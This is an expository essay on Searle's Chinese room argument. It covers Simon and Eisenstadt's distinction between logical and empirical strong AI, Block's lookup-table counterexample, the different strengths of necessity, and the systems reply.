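# Logical and Empirical Strong AI: Must a Program Have a Mind, or Can One Be Built That Understands?

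## Searle's Chinese room and the two versions of strong AI

Strong AI is the view that a computer running the right program has a mind, and understands and thinks in the same sense that people do. The American philosopher John Searle named the view in *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980) in order to argue against it. His argument used a thought experiment, the Chinese room, which became so prominent that by 1991 the computer scientist Pat Hayes had defined cognitive science as the ongoing project of refuting it, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument*.

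In 2002 the AI researchers Herbert Simon and Stuart Eisenstadt replied to Searle in *A Chinese Room that Understands*, which splits strong AI into two theses. Logical strong AI is the thesis that a program which passes the right test necessarily understands, and they conceded that Searle had refuted it. Empirical strong AI is the thesis that people can program a computer to meet the ordinary criteria of understanding. Simon and Eisenstadt held that Searle's argument does not refute this thesis and that working programs already support it.

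### The room

Searle's immediate target was a program from Roger Schank's group at Yale that answered questions about short stories, but he meant his argument to cover any program. His method was to take a theory of how minds work and imagine what it would be like if his own mind worked that way.

Searle imagines himself locked in a room. He knows no Chinese and doubts that he could tell Chinese writing from Japanese, or from meaningless squiggles. People outside give him a large batch of Chinese writing, then a second batch with rules in English for matching its symbols with those of the first. A third batch comes with more English rules, which connect its symbols with the first two batches and tell him which Chinese characters to hand back in response to characters of certain shapes. He can follow every rule by looking only at the characters' shapes.

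Unknown to Searle, the people outside call the first batch a "script" (in Schank's work, background knowledge about a familiar kind of situation, such as a meal in a restaurant), the second a "story" and the third "questions". They call the characters he hands back "answers" and the English rule book "the program". After a while he becomes so quick with the rules, and the programmers become so good at writing them, that nobody outside can tell his answers from those of a native speaker.

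For comparison, the same people also give Searle stories and questions in English, and he answers as any English speaker would. His English and Chinese answers look equally good to someone reading them. But Searle knows that he answered the English questions by understanding that the story was about a man and a hamburger, and the Chinese questions by matching shapes.

As the man in the room, Searle has the whole program and still understands no Chinese, so he concludes that having the program is not enough for understanding. He then concludes that Schank's computer does not understand either, because it has nothing he lacks. This second conclusion assumes that a computer running the program resembles the man in every respect that matters to understanding, which the story about the man does not establish. Much of the later dispute is over that assumption.

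Searle is more guarded about a further claim he attributes to strong AI, that such programs explain how people understand. On this view, when he understands English he may also be manipulating symbols, only more of them. Searle calls this "an incredible claim" but admits that he has not shown it to be false. He accepts as an empirical possibility that a program might play a part in human understanding, but says that nobody has yet given him any reason to believe it.

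Searle accepts that understanding can come in degrees. He says he understands stories in English well, in French less well, in German even less, and in Chinese not at all. But his argument needs only clear cases, and he takes his car and his adding machine to be clear cases of things that understand nothing. He puts the programmed computer in the same group, writing that its understanding is "zero," not partial or incomplete.

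### The terms of the dispute

Searle defined strong AI as the claim that "the appropriately programmed computer really is a mind". Weak AI is the claim that the computer "gives us a very powerful tool" for studying the mind, for instance by letting psychologists state and test their hypotheses more rigorously. A psychologist might test a theory of memory by writing a program that forgets words in the same order as students do, without supposing that the program remembers anything. Searle had no objection to such work. Wikipedia's *Chinese room* also quotes him saying that the correct simulation of a mind is a mind according to strong AI, but a model of one according to weak AI.

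Syntax is the form of symbols and the rules for handling them, and semantics is what the symbols mean. An example older than Searle's is the "paper machine" for chess that the British mathematician Alan Turing described in 1948, a list of instructions that a person carries out by hand. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that the operator of such a machine could write down "N-KB3" and pass it under the door without knowing that chess exists. The operator needs only the shapes and the rules, which are syntax. The chess player on the other side of the door also has to know that the string stands for a knight's move, which is semantics. Searle holds that his room shows that no amount of syntax is enough by itself for semantics.

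Intentionality is the philosopher's word for being about something. A desire for chocolate is about chocolate, whereas a pebble is not about anything. The word has little to do with intending to act. People often talk as if machines had intentionality, for example by saying that an automatic door knows when to open. Searle regards this as metaphor. In his view, people make tools for their own purposes and then describe the tools in terms that belong to those purposes. He grants that a computer "understands" a story in the same sense that the door "knows" someone is there, but he thinks that sense is not worth arguing about.

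A program is implemented when a physical system runs it. The philosopher Daniel Dennett has remarked that a program written out and left on a shelf cannot even add two numbers. David Chalmers, another philosopher, similarly points out that a recipe is not crumbly, but a cake baked from it may be. The man in Searle's room implements the program by working through the rule book. Searle claims that even running the program does not produce understanding, which goes beyond the trivial claim that a list of instructions on paper understands nothing.

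Turing proposed his test in 1950. A machine passes if judges cannot reliably tell it from a person in written conversation, and Turing thought that a machine that passed should count as intelligent. Searle already questions whether the test is adequate in his original paper. In a 1999 summary, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he says explicitly that the man in the room passes the test without understanding a word of Chinese.

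### What one imagined case can refute

The Chinese room is a story about something that never happened. Whether such a story can refute a claim depends on the claim.

"Every bachelor is unmarried" is a necessary truth because it holds in every possible case, and nobody needs to survey bachelors to check it. If someone could describe a married bachelor without contradiction, even an imaginary one, the sentence would not be a necessary truth. "Every bachelor on this street owns a dog" may well be true, but to refute it a critic would have to find a real bachelor on the street without a dog, not just imagine one.

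A single real bachelor who can cook is enough to establish the claim "some bachelor can cook," however many others cannot. To refute it, a critic would have to check every bachelor or give an argument that covers them all.

One thing is a sufficient condition for another if the second is present whenever the first is. Being a man is not sufficient for being a bachelor, since some men are married, but many men are bachelors. In the same way, if running a certain program is not sufficient for understanding, some systems that run it might still understand because of something else about them. Searle accepts that machines can think, since he says that brains are machines and that brains think, but he denies that running a program is sufficient for thinking.

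### Simon and Eisenstadt's two theses

Simon and Eisenstadt's division is based on this distinction between kinds of claim. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's summary of their chapter, logical strong AI is the thesis that a program that passes the Turing test will necessarily understand. Like "every bachelor is unmarried", it allows no possible exceptions. If the man in the room could pass without understanding, the thesis is false, however many real programs pass and do understand. Simon and Eisenstadt accept that Searle has found such a case.

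Their wording differs slightly from Searle's, since they write of a program that passes a test and he wrote of a computer with the right program. A program could pass the test without being the right one, because different programs might produce the same answers by quite different means.

Empirical strong AI, in the Encyclopedia's summary, is the claim that programmers could produce a machine which "convincingly satisfies ordinary criteria of understanding". It has the same form as "some bachelor can cook", so one working program would establish it, and an imagined program that fails would not count against it. Simon and Eisenstadt think the evidence for it is already overwhelming. They also hold that understanding is easier to establish in a machine than in a person, because we can see exactly how the machine works. Anthony Freeman, reviewing the volume in Times Higher Education's *Output*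 (2003), identifies this comparison as their main claim.

The division between the two versions makes their claim look clearer than it is. The Encyclopedia's formula is about what is possible. But the computer scientist William Rapaport, in his review of *Views into the Chinese Room*, quotes them as saying that a computer "has been programmed" to understand natural language, which is a claim about something already done. Rapaport is no ally of Searle's, but he found this underwhelming because each of the three programs they present implements only a partial theory of language understanding, though he did call it progress.

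A second difficulty is that the phrase "satisfies ordinary criteria" is ambiguous. If it means only that a program can give the answers by which people judge understanding, Searle has no reason to disagree, because he supposes the same about the man in the room. But Simon and Eisenstadt meant more, since according to the Encyclopedia they conclude that computers do understand, which Searle denies.

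### A reply from people who built programs

Herbert Simon (1916–2001), of Carnegie Mellon University, was one of the founders of AI and had been writing programs as models of human thinking for decades. This work included *The Simulation of Human Thought* (1961), written with his long-time collaborator Allen Newell, and *A Simulation of Memory for Chess Positions* (1972), written with Gilmartin, and it continued well after that. Wikipedia quotes him as declaring that the world now had "machines that think, that learn and create".

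Searle also addressed Simon's position in the 1980 paper, where he cites Newell and Simon as claiming that computers understand in exactly the sense that human beings do. Searle writes that he likes the straightforwardness of this claim and that it is the sort he will examine. The 2002 chapter is therefore a late answer from one of the people whose position Searle had set out to test. It came out the year after Simon's death, in a volume of twenty new essays that John Preston and Mark Bishop edited for the argument's twenty-first anniversary.

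Stuart Eisenstadt and Simon had already studied a closely related problem in *Human and Machine Interpretation of Expressions in Formal Systems* (Simon and Eisenstadt, 1998). They took a computer-implemented proof of Gödel's theorem, the result that a formal system such as that of *Principia Mathematica* contains statements it can neither prove nor disprove, and considered what a person or a computer would have to do to examine the proof, understand it and judge whether it is valid. They argued that a person needs a suitable semantics even to recognise the result as Gödel's theorem. To that extent they agreed with Searle that handling the symbols is not enough. But they found no difference between the processes that people and machines need for the task, and they proposed to model the human mind as a Turing machine (Turing's abstract model of a computer) with sensory inputs. Because their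 argument rests on an analysis of what the task requires, it will not persuade a reader who thinks that understanding involves something besides such processes.

This helps explain why the 2002 reply took the form it did. Someone who builds programs judges whether a particular system understands by testing it and examining how it works, and does not need a guarantee that everything that passes a test must understand. Still, the concession was unusual. Robert Damper, in *The Chinese Room Argument*, judged that many and perhaps most AI researchers think the argument already fails against the reply that the whole system understands, even if the man does not. On their view, Simon and Eisenstadt did not need to make the concession.

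Damper also asked which conception of AI, if any, the argument demolishes, and whether it leaves others untouched. Under Simon and Eisenstadt's division, this means asking whether logical strong AI is false and, if so, whether empirical strong AI survives. The second answer depends on how much Searle has shown. In his essay for the 2002 volume, which Rapaport quotes, he says that the syntactical processes of a running program could not by themselves "guarantee" semantic content. This leaves open the possibility that a computer might still have such content. But in the 1999 summary he also says that no computer, considered simply as a computer, "has anything the man does not have". If that is right, his argument applies to every computer that is said to understand only because of the program it runs, including the three that Simon and Eisenstadt put forward as evidence.

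## What it means for a program to have a mind necessarily

Simon and Eisenstadt gave up the thesis that a program that passes the right test necessarily understands. How much they gave up depends on what is supposed to guarantee the understanding and how strong the word "necessarily" is meant to be. The term "logical strong AI" covers two different claims, and an argument can refute one without refuting the other.

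### Passing a test and running a program

The behavioural version is the claim that whatever passes the Turing test understands. The program version is the claim that some program brings understanding to anything that runs it. In logical notation they look like this:

- Behavioural version: □∀x (x passes the Turing test → x understands)
- Program version: ∃P □∀x (x runs P → x understands)

The box means "necessarily", that is, in every possible case. ∀x means "for every thing x", ∃P means "there is a program P", and the arrow means "if … then". So the program version means that there is a program P such that, in every possible case, anything that runs P understands.

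Without the box, a program that nobody ever ran would satisfy the formula trivially, since nothing would have run it and failed to understand. With the box, anything that could run P must understand when it does, including a man with a rule book. Searle (1990), in *Is the brain's mind a computer program?*, gives an example of what this excludes. His computers give off heat and a humming noise, and he sees no logical reason why a computer could not also give off consciousness, although he thinks the idea scientifically out of the question. Such consciousness would come from the machine's physical make-up, and another machine running the same program might lack it, so it would not support the program version.

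The two versions also differ in what it takes to refute them. One possible system that passes the test without understanding refutes the behavioural version. To refute the program version, a critic has to show that for every program, something could run it without understanding. An example with one stupid program is not enough, because a defender can answer that it was the wrong program. Searle therefore leaves the program in his story open. "I can have any formal program you like," he writes in a passage quoted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Room Argument*, and he would still understand nothing.

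As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports it, Simon and Eisenstadt's logical strong AI is the behavioural version, while Searle targets the program version. In 1990 he asked whether a machine could think "just by virtue of implementing a computer program". The encyclopedia's reconstruction of his argument starts from the premise that, if strong AI is true, there is a program for Chinese such that any system running it thereby understands Chinese.

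A person can consistently hold the program version and reject the behavioural one. The philosopher Georges Rey is close to this position. He defends functionalism, the view that a mental state is defined by its causal role, and he objects that the Turing test tests only a system's inputs and outputs, while a functionalist also cares how the system gets from one to the other. In Rapaport's terms, two programs are weakly equivalent if they give the same outputs for the same inputs, and more strongly equivalent the more their algorithms and data structures are alike. A program that adds by carrying digits and a program that looks up every sum in a stored list can be weakly equivalent over the sums in the list, but they have little else in common. On the behavioural version, weak equivalence to a person who understands is enough for understanding, whereas a defender of the program version can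 require a stronger equivalence.

The behavioural version does imply the program version if some program ensures that whatever runs it passes the test. If everything that passes must understand, that program would give understanding to whatever runs it. Given such a program, refuting the program version would therefore also refute the behavioural version, but not vice versa.

Even the program version is much stronger than the claim that a computer can think. Hauser (1997), in *Searle's Chinese Box*, argues that the Chinese room gets much of its persuasive force from an equivocal use of "strong AI", and that it fails against the plain claims that computers can think or already do.

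### Block's lookup table

The philosopher Ned Block set out the best-known counterexample to the behavioural version in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), a year after Searle's paper. He first repairs the thesis, which is otherwise too easy to refute because a machine might pass the test by luck and human judges are gullible. For example, Joseph Weizenbaum's program ELIZA imitated a psychiatrist by picking out key words such as "father" and returning stock questions about them, and Weizenbaum's secretary asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it in private.

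Block therefore drops the judge and defines intelligence as "the capacity to produce a sensible sequence of verbal responses" to whatever anyone might type. He chooses the word "capacity" so that a paralysed person, or someone who prefers to play dumb, still counts as intelligent. He also grants, for the sake of argument, that "sensible" can be defined without circularity. By intelligence he means having thought or reason at all, rather than being cleverer than other people, so his question is close to Searle's question about understanding.

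Block then describes his machine, which starts from a list of every string of sentences that a typist could type in an hour. Since English has a finite number of words, this list is finite. A very large team goes through it and keeps each string that reads as a conversation in which one of the two parties always replies sensibly. To make the replies consistent, the team might answer as one particular person would, such as Block's Aunt Bertha.

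The machine stores the strings the team has kept. When the interrogator types a sentence, the machine finds the strings that begin with that sentence, picks one at random and types its second sentence. The interrogator answers, and the machine finds the strings that begin with those three sentences, picks one and types the fourth. This continues until the hour is up.

The team has prepared a sensible reply to anything the interrogator might type, so the machine meets the improved definition in full. But Block says it has "the intelligence of a toaster", since it only matches the input to a prepared reply and copies that reply out.

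Block supports the verdict with the case of Jones, who plays brilliantly against two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. Once people know this, they stop crediting Jones with the chess. Similarly, if the machine makes a clever pun, some member of the team thought of that pun for that exact point in that exact conversation. Block allows that a machine with general methods for learning and solving problems would have its own intelligence even though people built it, much as people's intelligence is their own even though their parents helped to produce it.

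He adds in a note that the machine would be just as stupid if a cosmic accident, rather than a clever team, had produced the same table, because its information processing would be just as elementary.

Block concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the processing that produces it, a doctrine he calls psychologism. He thinks this doctrine is not prejudiced in favour of creatures built like us. If we had traded and exchanged films with Martians for years, and then found that their minds worked on quite different principles from ours, it would be crude chauvinism to decide that they had never been intelligent. Psychologism rules out some ways of producing behaviour but need not require any particular one. Block admits that he cannot say what the missing "richness" of processing consists in, but he does not think he has to, just as someone can reject a definition of life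 that makes paper clips alive without having a better definition.

None of this counts against the program version, because the table-searching program is a poor candidate for P and a defender of strong AI can agree with Block about it. Block believes that some symbol-manipulating systems are intelligent, namely those in which the causal relations among the internal states mirror those among our mental states.

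### The size of the table

Suppose the vocabulary is 10,000 words and the whole exchange runs to 100 words, which people can speak in less than a minute. There are 10,000 possibilities for each word, so there are 10,000^100 = 10^400 possible exchanges. A common estimate for the number of atoms in the observable universe is about 10^80. Most of the 10^400 sequences are gibberish and the team would throw them out, but even if only ten words on average could sensibly come next at each point, 10^100 exchanges would remain.

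Block's own figure, for a full hour, is larger, at 10^1500 strings. He starts from the psychologist George Miller's estimate that there are 10^30 grammatical sentences of twenty words, arbitrarily supposes that 10^15 of them make sense, and allows a hundred sentences per hour.

Block also suggests ways to shrink the table. The machine could store the conversations as a branching tree, with a single reply to each thing the interrogator might say. On his figures, this leaves fifty free choices in the hour instead of a hundred, and so about 10^750 branches. The test could use only Basic English, which has 850 words, but 850^100 is still about 10^293. Real people get bored and lose track of the conversation, so a machine that only had to match them might manage with a smaller table and some of ELIZA's tricks. Block also imagines a region of the universe where matter is infinitely divisible and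 the whole table fits into a space the size of a head. He thinks some variant could possibly pass a test of realistic length, but he concedes that the tricks only postpone the combinatorial explosion. As far as anyone knows, nobody could build the full table in our universe.

This does not defend the behavioural version as a necessary truth, because the description of the table contains no contradiction, and a counterexample to a claim about every possible case does not need to be buildable. Block also answers the weaker claim that the link between sensible conversation and intelligence is only a law of human psychology. He argues that if the table breaks any law, it is a law of physics about how much information fits into a given space. In a world with different physics, people with exactly our psychology could exist alongside a working table, so the link would fail even though the laws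 of psychology held.

The lookup table matters much less for machines that we can actually build. A system that keeps up a long, unrestricted conversation cannot be doing it by pure lookup, because the table would be too large to store. In *In support of behavioral tests of intelligence* (2015), Stuart Shieber defends such tests against Block and cites his own paper, "There can be no Turing-Test–passing memorizing machines". If he is right that such machines are impossible, passing the test can still be evidence of intelligence, though not a guarantee.

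AI researchers, including Simon, had their own reply. He and Newell had written that the task of intelligence is to avert an exponential explosion of search, in which each further step of a task multiplies the work. At a conference in 1978, Dennett urged Block to amend the definition of intelligence to the capacity to respond sensibly without such an explosion. Block answers that the amended definition gives him what he wanted, since it includes a condition on what happens inside the system. He also finds it ambiguous, because some version of the table may qualify as intelligent if postponing the explosion for long enough is sufficient, while human beings may fail to qualify if a system has to avoid it altogether.

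The first of these answers is more informative. Simon's account of intelligence already included a condition on a system's inner workings, so he had little reason to defend a purely behavioural thesis and probably lost little by giving it up in 2002.

### Disagreeing about the table

Block's argument works only for someone who agrees that the table is stupid. Michael Dummett, whom Block quotes, thought that if a robot behaved in the ways essential to a speaker, we could credit it with implicit knowledge of the language as rightly as we credit a person, however different its insides. Ray Kurzweil makes a similar claim about Searle's room. If the system displays the apparent capacity to understand Chinese, he writes in a passage quoted by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, "it would have to, indeed, understand Chinese". Someone who thinks this way can say that the table merely surprises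 us because we did not expect such a mechanism to converse, and that if it did, we should change our expectations.

Another complaint is that Block has quietly changed the meaning of "intelligent", a word we ordinarily apply based on what people say and do. Block replies that we do judge by performance, but that our ordinary concept already allows for misleading performances, as with Jones. He also draws on the philosopher Hilary Putnam's point about words for natural kinds, such as "gold". Iron pyrites can look like gold without being gold, and chemists who say so are not redefining the word. If "intelligent" is such a word, something can meet all the everyday criteria for intelligence without being intelligent.

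A critic can also accept that the table is unintelligent but argue that its behaviour shows this, because it can't discuss yesterday's news and stops replying when its strings run out. Block answers that a castaway who has heard no news for twenty-five years is still intelligent. He adds that people can't keep replying forever either, since no human being could pass a Turing test that lasted five hundred years.

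Block relies here on the intuition that the table does not think, although his 1980 comment on Searle had objected that the Chinese room "depends for its force on intuitions that certain entities do not think". His defence is that we should ask where an intuition comes from. The intuition about the table comes from the extreme simplicity of what it does, which is a plausible reason for denying that something thinks. The intuition about the room has no such support, because Searle's man may be running a program of any complexity. The table is therefore a better counterexample to the behavioural version than the room is. A behaviourist can still say without contradiction that the table thinks, but must then accept that thinking can consist of finding a place in a list.

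### Three strengths of "necessarily"

So far "necessarily" has meant "in every possible case". A claim can be necessary in this sense because of what its words mean, as "every bachelor is unmarried" is. If logical strong AI were necessary for that reason, "understands" would have to mean something like "gives sensible answers" or "runs a certain kind of program". Block's table is meant as a counterexample to the first kind of definition. The second kind is implausible, since people talked about understanding long before programs existed, and someone who doubts that a computer understands is not making a mistake about English.

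Other truths hold in every possible world but could not have been discovered from the meanings of words alone. The standard example is that water is H2O. Chemists had to discover this, but Putnam and Saul Kripke argued in the 1970s that if it is true, it could not have been otherwise. If the rivers of some planet ran with a clear, drinkable liquid of a different composition, that liquid would, on their view, resemble water but not be water. A claim about what something is can therefore be necessary even though only experiments could have established it.

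Searle's own statement of strong AI fits this pattern. Searle writes that its supporters say programmed computers "must be thinking because that is all there is to thinking", not that they might be. A chemist could similarly say that H2O must be water because that is all there is to water.

The philosophers Paul and Patricia Churchland made a comparison of this kind in the same issue of *Scientific American*, using light. Suppose someone shakes a bar magnet in a dark room, sees no glow, and concludes that light cannot be electromagnetic. He would be wrong, as investigation has shown. The Churchlands argue that investigation could also show that meaning consists of symbol manipulation, even though Searle's room seems to contain no understanding. Searle answers that physics gives a causal account of light, whereas 0s and 1s have no physical powers to discover. He says their only relevant properties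 are abstract and already well known. He takes it as a logical truth that syntax is not enough for semantics. He is therefore answering a claim about the nature of thinking with a claim about what follows from definitions, and his reply depends on that supposed logical truth.

The weakest of the three kinds of necessity comes from the laws of nature. These laws prevent anything from travelling faster than light, but a world with different laws, where something did, involves no contradiction. In *The Conscious Mind* (1996), David Chalmers argues that any system with the same fine-grained functional organisation as a conscious brain, meaning the same pattern of causal relations among its parts, would have the same experiences. He thinks this follows from the laws of our world and not from the meaning of "conscious". He accepts that a perfect functional duplicate of a person with no experience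 at all, which philosophers call a zombie, is logically possible.

One of Chalmers's arguments is about gradual replacement. In a version described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a man called Otto has a disease that destroys his neurons one by one, and surgeons replace each with an artificial device that does the same job. Otto's behaviour never changes. If his experience faded along the way, at some stage he would have only dim sensations but sincerely report vivid ones, even though his brain was functioning normally. Chalmers finds this very implausible, though not contradictory, and concludes that Otto's experience would remain.

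Block's table is not a counterexample to this view, because its internal organisation is nothing like a brain's. But Chalmers's claim is about consciousness. It supports a conclusion about understanding only if we also assume that understanding depends on the same organisation or on consciousness itself.

The behavioural version might also survive as a law of nature. Perhaps the actual laws allow nothing to keep up sensible conversation indefinitely without being intelligent. Block considers this in a note and argues that such a regularity would need an explanation. If the explanation is that only a certain kind of cognitive structure can produce the conversation, he says, then intelligence is that structure and the conversation is only its effect.

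In *A Logical Hole in the Chinese Room*, Shaffer (2009) argues against Searle by imagining a world just like ours but with one added law of nature, under which meaning emerges from a sufficiently rich system of syntax, roughly as liquidity emerges from molecules. In that world, a man in a room could hand out perfect answers and still know no Chinese because his rule book was not rich enough, while richer systems did understand. We could not then draw a conclusion about syntax in general from his ignorance. Shaffer adds that this world may be the actual one, and that Searle has given no reason to think it impossible.

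Shaffer's example succeeds against anyone who infers from one man's failure to understand that symbol manipulation could never produce understanding. It is less damaging to Searle than Shaffer supposes, because Searle lets the man have any program, however rich. Also, if understanding arises in Shaffer's world only because of an extra law, then the same syntax without that law would come without understanding, so syntax alone would not guarantee it. Searle needs no more than this to attack the program version. The example does protect the weaker thesis that, given the laws of our world, whatever runs the right program understands.

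### A necessary thesis that needs evidence

The comparison with water leads to an objection that the philosopher Jerome Wakefield calls essentialist. In his view, the computational account of meaning is a scientific theory of what meaning is, rather than a report of what people ordinarily have in mind when they use the word. Such a theory is supported by how much it explains, and it may require us to give up some of our intuitions. In *The Chinese Room Argument Reconsidered*, Wakefield (2003) thinks that Searle's argument survives earlier objections but fails against this one, because it rests on an appeal to intuition that begs the question.

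The objection starts by supposing that understanding Chinese is a matter of running a certain program, as water is H2O. Searle imagines himself running the program and finds it obvious that no understanding is present. His confidence would be about as reliable as that of someone who, before modern chemistry, found it obvious that water was an element. If the theory is true, running the program without understanding Chinese is impossible, however easy it seems to imagine. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Block had made a related suggestion in 1980, that we may have to revise our concept of understanding to fit the facts if certain robots turn out to belong to the same natural kind as human beings.

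The objection does not show that the computational theory is true, and Wakefield does not claim that it does. He thinks such theories face a serious problem of indeterminacy, because the computation may not settle what the symbols mean. In Searle's example, the man in the room gets bored and decides to read the symbols as moves in a chess game, while a woman looking in through the window reads them as predictions about the stock market. The man shuffles the same symbols on either reading. But a person who thinks about hamburgers is usually thinking about hamburgers and not about share prices. A theory that identified meaning with computation would have to explain this difference.

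Still, the objection makes room for a thesis that fits neither half of Simon and Eisenstadt's division. Their labels combine two separate questions, one about what is claimed (must every such system understand, or can one?) and one about how to find out (by analysing concepts, or by looking at evidence). Someone can claim that whatever runs program P must understand, in every possible world, and offer the claim as a hypothesis for cognitive science to test. One working program would be enough to establish empirical strong AI, but not this claim. Establishing it would take a theory that explained understanding in both people and machines better than theories that appeal to biology.

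The conclusion that Searle refuted logical strong AI is therefore secure for the behavioural version, which Block's table refutes even without the Chinese room. For the program version, the conclusion depends on whether Searle's supposed logical truth about syntax holds.

The comparison with natural kinds is also a problem for Simon and Eisenstadt. Their empirical thesis is that a computer can satisfy the ordinary criteria of understanding, but iron pyrites satisfies many of the ordinary criteria for gold without being gold. If understanding turned out to be a biological process, as Searle believes, a program could satisfy all the ordinary criteria of understanding and still not understand.

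## Searle's argument against the necessity claim, and the replies

Searle made two arguments against the program version of logical strong AI, the claim that some program gives understanding to anything that runs it. The first, from 1980, relies only on the man in the room. The second, from 1984, is a more general argument about programs and minds, and it uses the room to support one of its premises. The replies affect the two arguments differently.

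### One man for every program

In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's reconstruction, the 1980 argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. If strong AI is true, there is a program for conversing in Chinese such that any system that runs it thereby comes to understand Chinese.
2. I could run that program without thereby coming to understand Chinese.
3. Therefore strong AI is false.

Here "I" is Searle, and a system can be a person as well as a machine.

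Since strong AI does not say which program it is, Searle has to rule out every program at once. He does this much as a geometer proves something about all triangles by drawing one and using nothing about it except that it has three sides. Take any program P. It consists of rules for handling symbols according to their shapes. A person with enough time and paper can follow such rules without knowing what the symbols mean, so a person could run P and understand nothing by doing so. Since P could have been any program, no program guarantees understanding. In logical notation:

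∀P ◇∃x (x runs P ∧ x does not understand)

The diamond means "possibly" and ∃x means "there is a thing x", so the formula means that for every program, something could run it without understanding. This is the exact negation of the program version.

The Churchlands thought that networks modelled on the brain, in which many simple units work at once, might escape Searle's argument. Searle answered in 1990 that a machine taking one step at a time can compute anything that a parallel machine can, so the man in the room can work through the network's operations one by one. He also imagined a "Chinese gym", a hall full of English speakers who carry out the operations of the network's nodes and connections. None of them knows any Chinese, and he saw no way for the hall as a whole to learn what the words mean. The Churchlands suggested that a big enough gym might have mental features that nobody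 in it has, as a brain has features that its neurons lack. Searle granted the possibility but said that any such features would have nothing to do with computation, because the lone man carries out an equivalent computation and does not understand. This answer assumes that if the man does not understand, nothing in his room does.

The philosopher Mark Sprevak has objected to the assumption that a person could run any program, and a program good enough for open conversation might take far longer than a lifetime to work through by hand. John Preston, who co-edited the 2002 volume, considers such limits irrelevant in principle. He is right when the argument is against a claim about every possible case, just as it does not matter that nobody could build Block's lookup table. But Searle also needs to know how things would be for the man, and the size of the task matters for that. Damper argues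 that nobody can know this because the feat is so far beyond human experience. He compares it to the philosopher Thomas Nagel's question of what it is like to be a bat.

### Is it a logical truth that syntax is not enough?

The 1984 argument does not mention the man:

1. Programs are purely formal, or syntactic.
2. Human minds have mental contents, or semantics.
3. Syntax by itself is neither constitutive of semantics nor sufficient for it.
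4. Therefore programs by themselves are neither constitutive of minds nor sufficient for them.

One thing is constitutive of another if the other consists in it, as being water consists in being H2O. The conclusion follows because if running a program were enough for having a mind, it would also be enough for having contents, since minds have contents. But the program is only syntax, so syntax would then be enough for semantics, which contradicts the premise about syntax.

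In Turing's early theory of computers, a purely formal rule might be to print a 0, move one square to the left and erase a 1. Such a rule works the same way whether the digits stand for wages, chess moves or nothing. Logicians likewise build an artificial language by first listing its symbols and the rules for combining them, and only afterwards, if they wish, assigning meanings.

Searle wrote in 1990 that the premise about syntax is "at one level" true by definition. When the Churchlands complained that he had assumed what he needed to prove, he replied that he had not argued much for it because he took it to be a logical truth. He used the example of the man who reads the Chinese symbols as chess moves to try to show that denying the premise leads to inconsistencies.

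This defence confuses the claim that syntax is not the same thing as semantics with the claim that syntax is not sufficient for semantics. The first is true by definition. Searle needs the second, which the definitions alone do not establish, because one thing can be sufficient for another without being the same thing. Being a square, for example, is sufficient for having four corners, but the two are not the same. Shaffer objects that calling the second claim a logical truth just asserts the conclusion that the Chinese room was supposed to establish.

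If Searle defined "formal" so that formal things have no meaning of their own, his premise about syntax would be safe, but his opponents could deny that running programs are purely formal in that sense. Georges Rey makes a similar point, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. He says that the objects a program manipulates can have meanings and normally do, although the program's rules do not mention those meanings. A clerk who alphabetizes a list of surnames looks only at the letters, but the surnames still refer to people.

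Rapaport rejects the premise about syntax. On his theory of "syntactic semantics", understanding is a special kind of syntactic structure, in which a system links words to concepts that it also represents syntactically. By contrast, according to Damper, the philosopher John Haugeland thinks that no serious AI researcher believes syntax is sufficient, because a real program must also be something that a physical system can carry out and that people can interpret.

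It is also unclear whether the Chinese room supports the premise or depends on it. In 1990 Searle said that the room had demonstrated the premise. In his 2002 essay, which Damper quotes, he says that the argument "rests on two absolutely fundamental logical truths", that syntax is not semantics and that simulation is not duplication. If the room rests on the premise, it cannot also be independent evidence for it. The claim about sufficiency is not true by definition, so it needs the room as evidence, and the 1984 argument is then no stronger than that thought experiment.

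### The systems reply

Strong AI attributes understanding to the system that runs the program. In the original story, this system includes the man, the ledger of rules, the stores of Chinese symbols and the scratch paper. Rey compares the man to a computer's central processing unit, the part that carries out instructions. Supporters of the systems reply agree that the man does not understand Chinese but say that the whole system does.

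Searle was almost embarrassed to answer this, because he could not see how adding bits of paper to a man who knows no Chinese could produce something that understands it. In his main answer, he imagines that the man memorises the rules and symbols, does all the calculations in his head and works outdoors. Everything in the system is now in the man. He still does not know what the Chinese word for "hamburger" means, so Searle concludes that the system does not know either.

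Some defenders then say that the man contains two subsystems, one for English and one for Chinese. Searle answers that the two are not remotely alike, because the English one knows that "hamburgers" refers to hamburgers, while the Chinese one knows only that one squiggle follows another. He sees no reason to credit the Chinese one with understanding except that it passes the Turing test, whose adequacy is part of the dispute. He adds that the stomach also processes information at some level of description, so by the same reasoning it would have understanding.

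The philosopher Jack Copeland thinks that Searle's move from the man to his parts is a fallacy. Damper retells Copeland's example, in which fanatical AI researchers take over part of a victim's brain and use it to solve tensor equations. The victim cannot solve such equations and does not know this is happening, but part of his brain solves them. So "he can't do it" does not entail "no part of him can do it". Copeland also rejects the reverse inference, from part to whole, in the original room. A clerk may have no taxable assets in Japan although his organisation has some. Damper objects that organisations can own things only because company law says so, which makes the clerk's case quite unlike the room. That is true, but Copeland is testing a form of inference, and one case with a true premise and a false conclusion is enough to show that the form is invalid.

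David Cole and Ned Block both deny that the man becomes the system by memorising it. They think the result would be more like multiple personality, with an English speaker and a Chinese speaker in one head, neither of whom would have to know what the other knew. Cole also imagines that each of his own neurons is conscious. The neurons would notice themselves squirting chemicals at their neighbours and would not believe that together they were producing an understanding of English. They would be wrong, and the man in the room might be wrong about Chinese for a similar reason.

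A few critics go further and say that the man himself might understand Chinese without realising it. Larry Hauser accuses Searle of moving too quickly from "it seems obvious to me that I understand nothing" to "I understand nothing". Damper remembers learning multiplication tables by rote and feeling that he understood them better the more he used them. But he admits that a schoolchild has a teacher and knows what the tables are for, while Searle's man does not know that he is answering questions.

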